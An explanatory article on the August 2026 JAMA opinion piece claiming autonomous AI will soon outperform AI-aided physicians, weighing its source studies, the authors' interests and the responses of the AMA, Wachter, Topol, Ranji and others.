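# The August 2026 JAMA article on whether AI outperforms doctors: its claims and the evidence

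## What the JAMA article is and where its numbers come from

In August 2026 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that artificial intelligence working alone will soon give better care than doctors in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking and deciding, and that a doctor who steps in to correct the AI is likely to make its work worse. They did not run an experiment themselves.

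The numbers in news coverage of the JAMA article came from other people's studies. The best-known pair, 60% for an AI system and 15.9% for doctors on difficult diagnoses, combines results from two separate papers, one with the AI's score and one with the doctors'.

Many readers still saw the article described as research. According to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile piece in an Australian trade outlet, the journal's own press release called it a "peer-reviewed study" and Forbes wrote of "new research". Others labeled it correctly. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, written for Axios, Owens (2026) called it a provocative opinion piece. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) also used "opinion piece", and Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, called it a commentary. Peer reviewers could check the article's argument and citations,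 but that would not make it a study, because the authors had no data of their own.

The publication date is almost certainly Monday, August 17. Owens, writing two days later, says Monday, and both Advisory Board and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, give August 17. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) give August 14, but they share a fact-checker and much of their wording, so they count as a single source.

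### The authors and their interests

Emanuel is a physician and bioethicist, a professor and vice provost at the University of Pennsylvania, and a former White House health policy adviser. Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the same university. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides online primary care with the help of AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

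Both Khoslas therefore stand to gain if regulators and insurers come to accept care without a doctor. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Neal Khosla wrote on X that Curai set out to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. A closer link is that the 60% score and another of the headline results come from OpenAI models. The Medical Republic adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health care companies, so three of the four authors have some commercial stake in the field.

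The Medical Republic says *JAMA* should never have run the piece but concedes that the journal did not hide who the authors were. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist and longtime critic of conflicts of interest in medicine, replied that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and asked that they all be held to the same standard. Such an interest can shape which studies an author picks and how generously the author describes them, but it cannot change what an OpenAI model scored in an experiment run by a team at Harvard Medical School and several Boston hospitals. Some of the source studies do have conflicts of interest of their own, because researchers at Google and Microsoft tested their own companies' medical systems.

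The authors are also open about writing to persuade. Baker-Butler told Southwick that health system leaders are ignoring the issue and that the article was meant to make them face it. Emanuel wants liability, payment and regulation discussed before the technology arrives.

### The five tasks and the review behind them

The claim concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. ChatGPT brought them to the public in November 2022. In the JAMA article the authors hold that LLMs already rival or outperform licensed doctors at five tasks:

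- gathering the relevant information from the patient
- working out which conditions could explain the illness
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease

According to Medical Economics, the authors' evidence on chronic disease covers high blood lipids, osteoarthritis, diabetes and breast cancer. The claim excludes surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and other manual work, because robots cannot yet do it unaided.

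Two terms recur throughout the debate. "AI alone", or "autonomous AI", means that the system makes a decision that no clinician reviews. An "AI-aided physician" sees the system's output and then makes the final decision; the authors also call this arrangement a hybrid.

The stated basis of the JAMA article is a "review of all published articles on AI in medicine since January 1, 2024". Two weeks later, Emanuel and Baker-Butler described the review more narrowly, as covering all articles that compare doctors with AI, in a reply that the physician Robert Wachter published in his newsletter (Wachter 2026, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*). They said they started at January 2024 to be sure of looking at the best and most recent models. Wachter's book on AI in medicine is one of the JAMA article's targets, and Emanuel says it also got him interested in the subject.

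The two descriptions differ greatly in scope. Many thousands of articles on AI in medicine have appeared since 2024, and most contain no head-to-head comparison, so the narrower description is more believable. Both descriptions give a subject and a starting date, but repeating the search would also require the databases, the search terms and the rules for including or excluding studies, which a systematic review normally supplies.

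The authors cite a randomized trial of insulin dosing from 2023, so they did not apply their starting date strictly. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. According to epocrates, the authors dismissed it because 80 of the 83 used older versions of ChatGPT, and they set aside another study because it left out the strongest models. That reasoning is fair, since results from old models are weak evidence about new ones, but it should apply to favorable results as well. One of the authors' main pieces of evidence is a trial of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

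### The vocabulary of the source studies

The 60% figure comes from *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, in which Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave several LLMs 377 cases from the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. At such a conference, an expert physician who usually had no part in the patient's care receives a prepared account of a real patient's illness, including the history and early test results. The expert reasons toward a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and the published report then includes what further tests showed and what the patient had. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and its predecessor have printed these reports, called **CPC cases**, since 1923.

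CPC cases are real and hard, but they are also teaching material, so somebody has already picked out the facts that matter and put them in order. Buckley and colleagues themselves warn that careless use of the series can overstate how well AI would do in real-life diagnosis. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), the other paper behind the headline pair, the researchers gave their model history sections with a median length of 1,031 words.

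A **vignette** is a written summary that stands in for the patient in a test. The account at the start of a CPC case is a long vignette, and other researchers write shorter ones for their tests. A **patient actor** plays a patient from a script, so the doctor or the AI has to ask questions to get the information. Actors are therefore better than vignettes for testing how well a doctor or an AI takes a history. But the actors aren't sick, so these tests can't measure whether patients get better.

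A **differential diagnosis** is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's illness. McDuff and colleagues give a sample list from their model that ranks Sézary syndrome, a rare lymphoma that affects the skin, first and psoriasis fifth of ten. **Top-1 accuracy** is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is first on the list, and **top-10 accuracy** is the share in which it is anywhere in the first ten. If the patient in the sample had psoriasis, the list would count as correct only under the top-10 measure. The choice of measure made a large difference for o3, the OpenAI model with the 60% top-1 score, which reached 84% for top-10 on the same cases.

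o3 is a **reasoning model**, an LLM that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI brought out the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. GPT-4 is an LLM but no reasoning model. Most of the studies in the authors' review predate reasoning models or did not include them.

Grading up to ten diagnoses for each of 377 cases means deciding thousands of times whether an answer such as "cutaneous lymphoma" matches the recorded one. Researchers now often use an **LLM judge**, a language model that grades answers in place of a human. Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, and checked its grades against physicians' on 1,467 lists from earlier studies. The two agreed 86% of the time. That is good enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but roughly one grade in seven differed from a physician's, so a gap of two or three points between systems deserves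 little weight. McDuff and colleagues had a Google model answer yes or no for each diagnosis and also had specialists grade the lists, with broadly similar results.

The last term, **physician baseline**, means the doctors' score that researchers compare an AI system against, together with the conditions those doctors worked under, since the conditions affect the score. In McDuff and colleagues' experiment, 20 internists had the right diagnosis in their top ten in about a third of cases when they had only the written case, and in 44.4% when they could also use internet search and their usual references.

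### The headline numbers and their sources

The comparisons that the authors and the trade press repeat most come from the two papers on CPC cases and five other studies. In 2025, Google published a test of its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an LLM system for medical conversations, and Microsoft tested its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which orders tests step by step and tracks their cost. Also in 2025, Zeltzer and colleagues compared treatment recommendations from AI and from doctors in visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. A 2024 trial measured how well doctors reasoned through diagnoses with access to GPT-4 and how well GPT-4 did alone. The 2023 insulin trial tested a voice assistant that told patients with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their dose.

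Medical Economics has the longest list of these results. AMIE's treatment scores and GPT-4's scores come from epocrates, and the dollar amounts and Cedars-Sinai percentages come from Physicians Practice.

| Measure | AI | Doctors | AI system | Cases | Doctors in the comparison | Source study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first on the list | 60% | 15.9% | o3 (OpenAI) | AI: 377 CPC cases; doctors: 302 CPC cases | 20 US internists | AI: Buckley and colleagues, 2025; doctors: McDuff and colleagues, 2023 |
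| Favorable ratings for eliciting the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% | AMIE (Google) | 159 simulated visits with patient actors | Primary care physicians | Google's AMIE study, 2025 |
| Favorable ratings for reviewing symptoms across the body | 88% | 35% | AMIE | The same 159 visits | Primary care physicians | Google's AMIE study, 2025 |
| Favorable ratings for taking the past medical history | 85% | 50% | AMIE | The same 159 visits | Primary care physicians | Google's AMIE study, 2025 |
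| Appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% | AMIE | The same 159 visits | Primary care physicians | Google's AMIE study, 2025 |
| Cost per case | $2,396 | $2,963 | AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (Microsoft) | 56 difficult cases | Physicians without colleagues, textbooks or internet | Microsoft's study, 2025 |
| Optimal treatment recommendation | 77.1% | 67.1% | Cedars-Sinai's AI system | 461 real patient visits | Treating physicians with access to the AI's recommendations | Zeltzer and colleagues, 2025 |
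| Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 92% | 76% | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Vignettes of real patients | Physicians using GPT-4 | GPT-4 trial, 2024 |
| Median time to the optimal insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days | Voice assistant | Patients with type 2 diabetes | Physicians adjusting the dose in standard care | Insulin trial, 2023 |

The "19.1% lower cost" in the news stories is the $567 difference between the two dollar figures divided by the doctors' $2,963. In the same experiment, with an $8,000 testing budget, Microsoft's system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as the doctors.

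In the first row, the doctors and o3 worked on different but overlapping sets of cases. The doctors' 302 cases appeared between June 2013 and August 2023, and o3's 377 between January 2015 and February 2025. Many cases must be in both sets, since the journal printed only one such series, but each set also includes cases missing from the other. Medical Economics and epocrates both wrongly describe the doctors' cases as a subset of o3's.

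Only the Cedars-Sinai visits and the insulin trial involved real patients under care at the time. The studies in the other rows used written cases or actors. Emanuel told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, which he blames on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment.

The authors rely mainly on two reviews for their claim about supervision, which is separate from their comparison of AI with doctors. One is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The other is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies of doctors working with AI.

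The models in the table are old by the standards of the field. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Buckley and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, for one experiment in a later version of their paper. The JAMA article argues that the age of the evidence strengthens its case. It adds that many researchers tested models without instructions suited to the medical task, which would make the scores too low. The article is probably right that a current model would do better on written cases than the table shows.

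## The three main positions: AI alone, doctors in charge, or wait for patient outcomes

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues against the view that the best care will come from doctors who use AI. It names three proponents of this view: the American Medical Association (AMA), the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, and Robert Wachter, author of *A Giant Leap*.

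Other critics, including the cardiologist Eric Topol and the hospital physician Sumant Ranji, say it is too early to decide which approach is better. Researchers have mostly measured the quality of decisions and have seldom tracked what happened to the patients.

### AI alone

Emanuel and his co-authors make four claims, and the last should follow from the other three:

1. LLMs already rival or outperform licensed doctors at the five cognitive tasks, from questioning the patient to managing chronic disease.
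2. The gap will widen, because the models improve quickly while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than a doctor and an AI together.
4. AI alone will therefore probably give the best care at these tasks, and it will be ready for real use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

The JAMA article says that AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors now, but its case against supervision applies only where AI is consistently better. If doctors and AI are equally good at choosing tests, the argument gives a hospital no reason to remove the doctor. The case therefore depends on AI either having a clear lead today that holds up in ordinary practice or gaining one later as the gap widens.

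When people challenge the evidence, Emanuel points to the widening gap between AI and doctors. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED story, he told critics that the forecast looks four years ahead and asked whether they really doubted that AI would be far ahead of doctors by then. Few people would doubt that models will improve, but the evidence that doctors are getting worse is thinner. Medical Economics mentions one documented case, in which colonoscopy specialists' own skills declined after they worked with AI assistance. If the same happens in diagnosis, it weakens the case for supervision in two ways, because doctors would be worse both at diagnosing patients themselves and at judging the AI's mistakes.

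Emanuel explained the claim about supervision to Southwick with an imagined AI that is right 99.9% of the time. To extend his example, suppose a supervising doctor always catches the AI's one mistake in 1,000 decisions but also wrongly overrules 1% of the correct ones. The doctor then removes one error and adds about ten. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, the same doctor would add eight errors but could catch 200.

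More generally, let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the doctor spoils. Supervision raises accuracy only if

*c* × (1 − *p*) > *f* × *p*

If the AI is 80% accurate, a supervising doctor improves results only if they are more than four times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. At 99.9% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 999. This is why Emanuel says that supervision becomes more harmful as AI improves, even if the doctors stay just as good.

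But the sum treats all errors as equal, even though some do more harm than others. Catching one missed heart attack may outweigh the harm of ten needless changes of blood pressure pill. Emanuel's 99.9% is also hypothetical, and well above the scores for diagnosis and treatment in the studies the authors cite.

The article's evidence that doctors spoil good decisions comes from pooled experiments on people working with AI and from research on **algorithm aversion**, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. About three quarters of studies of algorithm aversion found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

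They also use chess as a precedent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers. But this history fits their rule badly, because for some years, perhaps as many as twelve, computers reliably beat unaided humans while the best mixed teams still beat computers. If medicine went the same way, doctors using AI would remain the best option for some time after AI had passed unaided doctors. The chess precedent therefore supports their view of the eventual outcome much better than it supports the 2030 date.

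The article lists caveats that news stories often dropped. Besides the heavy use of simulated cases and the exclusion of manual work, it mentions a few studies since 2024 in which doctors alone did as well as AI or better, for instance when diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and cases with atypical features. LLMs can also still behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to trip them up. According to epocrates, the article makes an exception for radiology, on the view that doctors and AI work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten the doctors. Emanuel told Southwick that AI will inevitably make mistakes, and that hospitals will need doctors who can work without it during a power cut or cyberattack.

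The written claim is therefore narrower than its reputation. The JAMA article calls its conclusion "unsettling" but says it "seems probable". Vinod Khosla was less guarded on X, where he asked, according to The Medical Republic, "Game mostly over for human doctors vs. AI?" Later pieces by Emanuel and Khosla are milder. Emanuel (2026), an op-ed written with Baker-Butler for the health news site STAT, limits its claim to "some" tasks in its headline, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla and a co-author grant that doctors who use AI may be a perfectly good way to deliver care. They ask for a willingness to experiment with AI in control, which is much easier to accept than the prediction, and many of the critics below could agree to it.

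### Doctors in charge

The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI's role is to assist. According to the AMA, its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, voted in June 2026 that AI should be a tool for doctors and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The ACP also says AI should complement, and never replace, the reasoning of doctors and other clinicians.

John Whyte, a physician and the AMA's chief executive, gave the best-known reply to the JAMA article. He wrote on LinkedIn that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but that medicine "is not a collection of tasks". This is a large concession, because if AI does beat doctors at the five tasks, the AMA has to explain what else medicine involves and why that requires a doctor. Whyte explained little of this in his remarks to Owens, in which he called medicine an art and asked whether anyone with chest pain would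 want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Chest pain is an awkward example because emergency care involves a lot of the physical work that the authors leave to humans.

The AMA gave a fuller answer in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it published with the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society the day after the JAMA article. The two groups set out five lasting responsibilities of doctors. Three concern the profession itself: leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and training successors. The other two bear directly on the dispute. Doctors should preserve trust through human contact, and they should exercise clinical judgment, which the two groups describe as weighing evidence and competing risks and then making a decision that suits the patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

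In the kind of case they have in mind, an elderly woman has an irregular heartbeat and often falls. A blood thinner would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of a serious bleed. An AI may estimate both risks better than any doctor can, but the right choice also depends on whether she fears a stroke or a bleed more and how she wants to live, and someone has to find that out and help her decide.

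The framework states principles and cites no studies. It gives no evidence that doctors are good at learning what patients want, or that an AI would be bad at it. It is also more flexible than Whyte's remarks suggest. The AMA says the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it wants doctors to help decide which responsibilities can safely pass to other staff, patients or technology. The disagreement with Emanuel is therefore partly about who decides which responsibilities doctors give up.

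Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make a stronger case in a commentary for *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. Their argument is about what comes after diagnosis. Clinical trials and guidelines reflect the patients studied, and real patients often differ because they have several illnesses at once, live in difficult circumstances, or want something other than what the trial measured. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to take responsibility for that decision. Parsons and Rodman see this as the clinician's lasting role.

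Treatment is one of the five tasks, and Emanuel and his co-authors count an AI as good at it when it prescribes what the guidelines recommend. If Parsons and Rodman are right, a doctor who departs from a guideline for a good reason would give better care but score lower on such a test.

Parsons and Rodman also write that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who signs off on dozens of AI decisions an hour would not meet that condition. Their view therefore does not support a health system that wants a human in the loop mainly to have someone to blame.

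The argument from accountability contains two claims. The first is that people who have to answer for a result make better decisions. Researchers could test that, and it may not always be true, since a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that the patient doesn't need. The second is that patients are owed a person who answers for their care, however good the decisions are. No experiment can refute that, but the one who answers does not obviously have to be a doctor, because a hospital or a software company can also be made to pay for its mistakes. The AMA itself moved some way in this direction in November 2026, when it asked for laws to shield doctors from liability if an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Doctors can reasonably refuse to pay for a faulty product, but refusing makes it harder for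 them to argue that they are irreplaceable because they answer for the outcome.

Some clinicians put more weight on intuition. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, wrote in Advisory Board's briefing that several times something felt wrong about a patient even though scans and scores showed no change. Ackerson acted on the feeling and believes that doing so changed the outcome each time. Whatever prompted the feeling may well be missing from a written case. But people remember the hunches that came true, and Ackerson doesn't say how many didn't.

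Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, belongs only partly in this group. Emanuel and his co-authors summarize Wachter's book as saying that AI-aided physicians will provide the top tier of care and AI alone the "economy class". Wachter accepts their main premise when somebody has already selected the facts, and he agrees that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to turn a patient's muddled story into an accurate summary, which many doctors thought only they could do.

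Months before the JAMA article, Wachter told the blog Health Populi (2026) that the value of a human in the loop should be tested. He asked what happens if the doctor costs $500 and the AI is free, or if the doctor has no appointment for a month. He argued that primary care doctors have more recommended work than fits into a day, and concluded that patients with simple problems such as high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection may not need a doctor to get a prescription. Walker and Gorenstein (2026), in *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, describe him as cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a golden age of medicine. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, he and Emanuel have also argued on the same side, in a *JAMA* article with Alon Bergman that proposed licensing autonomous AI systems much as states license doctors.

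They disagree about everything doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. Wachter compares doctors to a hotel doorman. Managers who think of a doorman as someone who opens doors can replace him with an automatic door, and notice only afterward what else he did for guests. Wachter suspects something similar would happen in medicine. He thinks patients with a serious or frightening illness will still want a human guide, even when the AI is very good.

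Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in Wachter's newsletter that keeping doormen doesn't kill anybody. Doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, they write, and between 15% and 35% of older Americans living outside institutions receive drugs that geriatricians consider inappropriate for their age. They compare doctors aided by AI to people driving cars with automatic safety features. By their figures, such cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

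Their numbers are good evidence against the view that today's care is safe. But they don't show that an AI would have made fewer of those mistakes, and they don't account for the other things doctors do. The two do state the issue fairly, as whether doctors' other contributions outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping them involved, but nobody has quantified either the contributions or the loss.

Prasad agrees that patients will always need human contact, but argues that this need does not by itself justify the doctor's job as it exists now. He guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week in long conversations about the end of life, and asks why the person offering comfort has to be an oncologist. He suggests that a nurse with an excellent bedside manner who visits the patient at home might do it better.

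EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a social network for physicians, in which 99% said doctors should have the final say over AI recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions unsupervised. The survey is good evidence of how hard autonomous AI would be to introduce, but weak evidence of whether it would work, because doctors have a stake in the answer.

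The dispute had reached national politics by the end of September. Landi (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had told patients that AI could give them a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". In the same week, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care. Doctors reacted angrily to Kennedy, although using AI for a second opinion still involves a doctor and is a much smaller change than Emanuel and his co-authors predict.

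### Wait for patient outcomes

Topol thinks AI's biggest contribution to medicine so far is reading medical images more accurately, and Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, stresses that randomized trials have confirmed this. He applied the same standard to the JAMA article, writing on X that the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies behind it did not take place in real-world medicine.

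Ranji explains why that matters with an idea from research on health care quality. In the 1960s the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed looking at care in three parts. **Structure** is what a clinic has, such as its staff and equipment. **Process** is what clinicians do, such as checking the eyes of patients with diabetes every year. **Outcome** is what happens to the patients, such as whether they keep their sight. Process is much easier to measure than outcome, because a clinic can count eye examinations this month but may have to wait ten years to count cases of blindness. Hospitals and insurers therefore built most of their quality programs around process.

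According to Ranji, the results were sobering. Some process measures were strongly linked to better outcomes, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence of benefit. The scores also often missed unintended harm and things patients care about, such as trust and communication. He fears that people who evaluate AI are about to repeat the mistake.

All five tasks in the JAMA article are what Donabedian called processes, and the headline results measure processes too. Listing the correct diagnosis first and choosing a cheaper set of tests are steps toward helping a patient. Even the 15 days in the insulin trial measure how soon patients reached the right dose, not how many later had a heart attack or lost a foot.

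How much this weakens the article's case depends on the task. Diagnostic accuracy is probably one of the better measures of process, since a misdiagnosed patient usually gets the right treatment only by luck. But many illnesses clear up whatever the diagnosis, and others have no good treatment, so a large gain in diagnostic accuracy could produce a much smaller gain in health. It could also do harm if longer lists of possible diseases led to more biopsies and scans. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. Clinicians in that trial used the AI as an aid, so the result is as much a reason for caution about AI-aided physicians as about AI alone.

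The AMA makes the same objection. Whyte told WIRED that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, medicine's gold standard, and that some contradict the JAMA article's conclusion. His example was research from February 2026 in which most people failed to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Wachter cites an Oxford study with similar findings, but Emanuel and Baker-Butler dismiss it because its volunteers were describing someone else's scripted illness. Whyte also wrote an op-ed about a Utah program that lets AI prescribe on its own. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that he insisted in the op-ed on rigorous evaluation before such systems enter patient care.

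But the AMA's demand for outcome data supports only part of its case. If better decisions on paper don't prove that AI alone gives better care, they don't prove that doctors with AI do either, and most American doctors already use AI in some part of their work. Ranji is more consistent. He asks for real-world comparisons of outcomes, safety and patient experience before anyone replaces clinicians or clinician-AI teams, and he doesn't predict the results.

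Emanuel agrees that such studies are necessary. He told Southwick that researchers also need better figures on how often doctors misdiagnose, because nobody can say whether an AI is safe enough without comparing it to the doctors it would replace. But if AI alone would make fewer fatal mistakes, waiting for the studies would lead to avoidable deaths. A closely monitored trial is an option between waiting and deploying AI everywhere, since it would give some patients the new form of care and let researchers learn from the results.

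### Is the dispute only about forecasts?

Prasad finds the debate a little pointless. He thinks it entirely possible that AI will make many medical decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors who overrule it will do harm. But the authors and their critics are arguing about what AI might do later, while a debate over whether to give a patient one cancer drug or two affects what happens in the clinic tomorrow. Prasad says he is curious how much of his own work AI will take over, and that the only way to find out is to wait.

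He is right about the date. No evidence points to 2030 in particular, and "some, maybe many" workflows is so loose that a handful of automated prescription renewals might satisfy it. But the authors also claim that AI already does as well as doctors at five tasks and that supervision by a weaker partner lowers performance. Researchers can check both claims now. Forecasts also matter to people whose decisions take years to make or to take effect. A student who enters medical school in 2026 will not practice independently until well into the 2030s, and legislators often take years to change malpractice law.

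### What divides the positions

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. **Does AI diagnose complex cases better than doctors?** Emanuel and his co-authors need a clear lead here, since their case against supervision fails without one. Wachter, Parsons and Rodman largely grant the lead for written cases.
2. **Does AI choose tests better and at lower cost?** A smaller bill counts as an improvement only if patients come to no harm from the tests that nobody ordered.
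3. **Does AI take histories, recommend treatment and manage chronic illness better?** The authors think that AI can get the facts from patients unaided. Parsons and Rodman doubt that a "correct" treatment exists to score against.
4. **Does a supervising doctor improve or worsen the AI's decisions?** On this the AMA and the authors flatly contradict each other, and the answer may differ from task to task.
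5. **Do results on written cases carry over to real patients?** Topol and Ranji consider this the question that has to come before any verdict, and Emanuel concedes that few studies address it.
6. **What would have to be settled before AI treats patients alone?** Better data would help, but someone also has to decide who answers for a mistake, and how much accuracy a patient may give up in order to see a human being.

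## Does AI diagnose complex cases better than doctors?

AI diagnoses difficult cases much better than general internists do when somebody has already written up the case. The headline figures of 60% for AI and 15.9% for doctors overstate the gap, because those doctors worked from memory. When doctors in the same experiment could look things up, they put the correct diagnosis first in 24.3% of cases. The experts who present these cases at conferences do far better, and OpenAI's o3 did about as well as they did. There is much less evidence on how AI compares with doctors at the start of an illness, before anyone has gathered the facts.

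### The doctors behind the 15.9%

McDuff and colleagues at Google mainly wanted to know whether an LLM could help doctors. They trained a medical version of PaLM 2, then one of Google's language models, posted their results in 2023 and published them in *Nature* in April 2025. In the *Nature* version they call the model AMIE, which is also Google's name for the conversational system it tested on patient actors.

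The researchers split 20 US internists into ten pairs, and both doctors in each pair read the same set of about 30 CPC cases. For each case, both doctors first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without using books or the internet. One doctor, chosen at random for each case, then revised their own list using search engines and medical references, most often UpToDate, while the other revised theirs using the Google model.

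The correct diagnosis was at the top of 15.9% of the first, unaided lists. The researchers also ran the model by itself, so they had four sets of scores for the same cases. The last row of the table adds o3's scores on a separate set of cases.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the first ten | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors from memory | 15.9% | 33.6% | 302 |
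| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.4% | 302 |
| Doctors with the Google model | 25.2% | 51.7% | 302 |
| Google model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 302 |
| o3 alone | 60% | 84% | 377 |

Buckley and colleagues, who tested o3, compared it with the doctors who had search, and rounded those doctors' scores to 24% and 45%. The JAMA article instead uses the lower score of the doctors without search. Because the article is about who would give patients better care, and doctors with a puzzling patient do look things up, the 24.3% scored by doctors with search is the better figure. The lower score is fair for comparing knowledge and reasoning, since o3 also took the test without a search tool.

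o3 was right almost four times as often as the doctors if their accuracy is taken as 15.9%, a lead of 44 percentage points, and about two and a half times as often if it is taken as 24.3%, a lead of 36 points. Microsoft's later results also favored AI. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

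The Google model was tested in the same experiment as the doctors, and its score of 29.2% was only five points higher than that of the doctors who had search. About 31 points of o3's 36-point lead over the doctors therefore depend on how much better o3 is than a Google model from 2023, and those two systems took different tests with different graders. This makes the comparison between o3 and the doctors less precise than the two percentages suggest.

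### Could the mismatch explain the gap?

The doctors' cases are not a subset of o3's. McDuff and colleagues count 56 of their cases as appearing in 2013 and 2014, before o3's set begins. The doctors' set also has no cases from 2019 or from after August 2023, and o3's set covers both periods. The mistaken idea that the doctors' cases are a subset probably comes from a figure caption in the first version of the o3 paper.

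If o3 had easier cases, that would explain part of its lead, but the doctors' results make a large effect unlikely. On the cases from 2022 and 2023, doctors with search put the correct diagnosis first 29.2% of the time, compared with 24.3% overall, while doctors working from memory did slightly worse than they did overall. Both differences are much smaller than o3's 36-point lead.

Grading is a bigger worry because both teams relied on an LLM judge for these scores, with a Google model grading the doctors and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grading o3. McDuff and colleagues also scored GPT-4 on 70 cases that another team had already used and got different results, which they attributed to disagreement about how specific a diagnosis must be to count as correct. For example, judges might differ on whether to accept "lymphoma" when the patient had one rare type of it.

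GPT-4.1's grades differed from physicians' grades on 14% of the lists that Buckley and colleagues used to check it. As a rough worst case, if GPT-4.1 made errors at the same rate on o3's lists and every error favored o3, o3's true score would be about 46%, still nearly double that of the doctors with search.

Some of the conditions favored the doctors. They saw the scans and tables of test results, while the Google model and o3 had only the text. The doctors with search also seem to have been a little stronger, or luckier with their cases. Before they got any help, 37% of their lists contained the correct diagnosis, against 29% for the doctors who later used the model, so search probably accounts for only part of the rise from 15.9% to 24.3%. On the other hand, Google paid the doctors a flat market rate whether or not they were right, so they had less reason to try hard than they would with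 a sick patient.

### Doctors who used the Google model

The doctors who had help from the Google model did worse than the model alone. This fits the JAMA article's claim that adding a doctor can worsen the results of a better AI, though the difference was small in how often the first diagnosis listed was correct (25.2% against 29.2%) and clearer in how often the first ten included the correct one (51.7% against 59.1%).

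The model did help the doctors, who added about twice as many correct diagnoses with it as with search. In 73 cases, a doctor added the correct diagnosis after consulting the model, and in 11 cases, a doctor dropped it. With search, the figures were 37 and 12. Doctors took a little over seven minutes per case with either tool. But the model hardly helped them choose which diagnosis to put first. On that measure, doctors with the model finished less than one point ahead of those with search.

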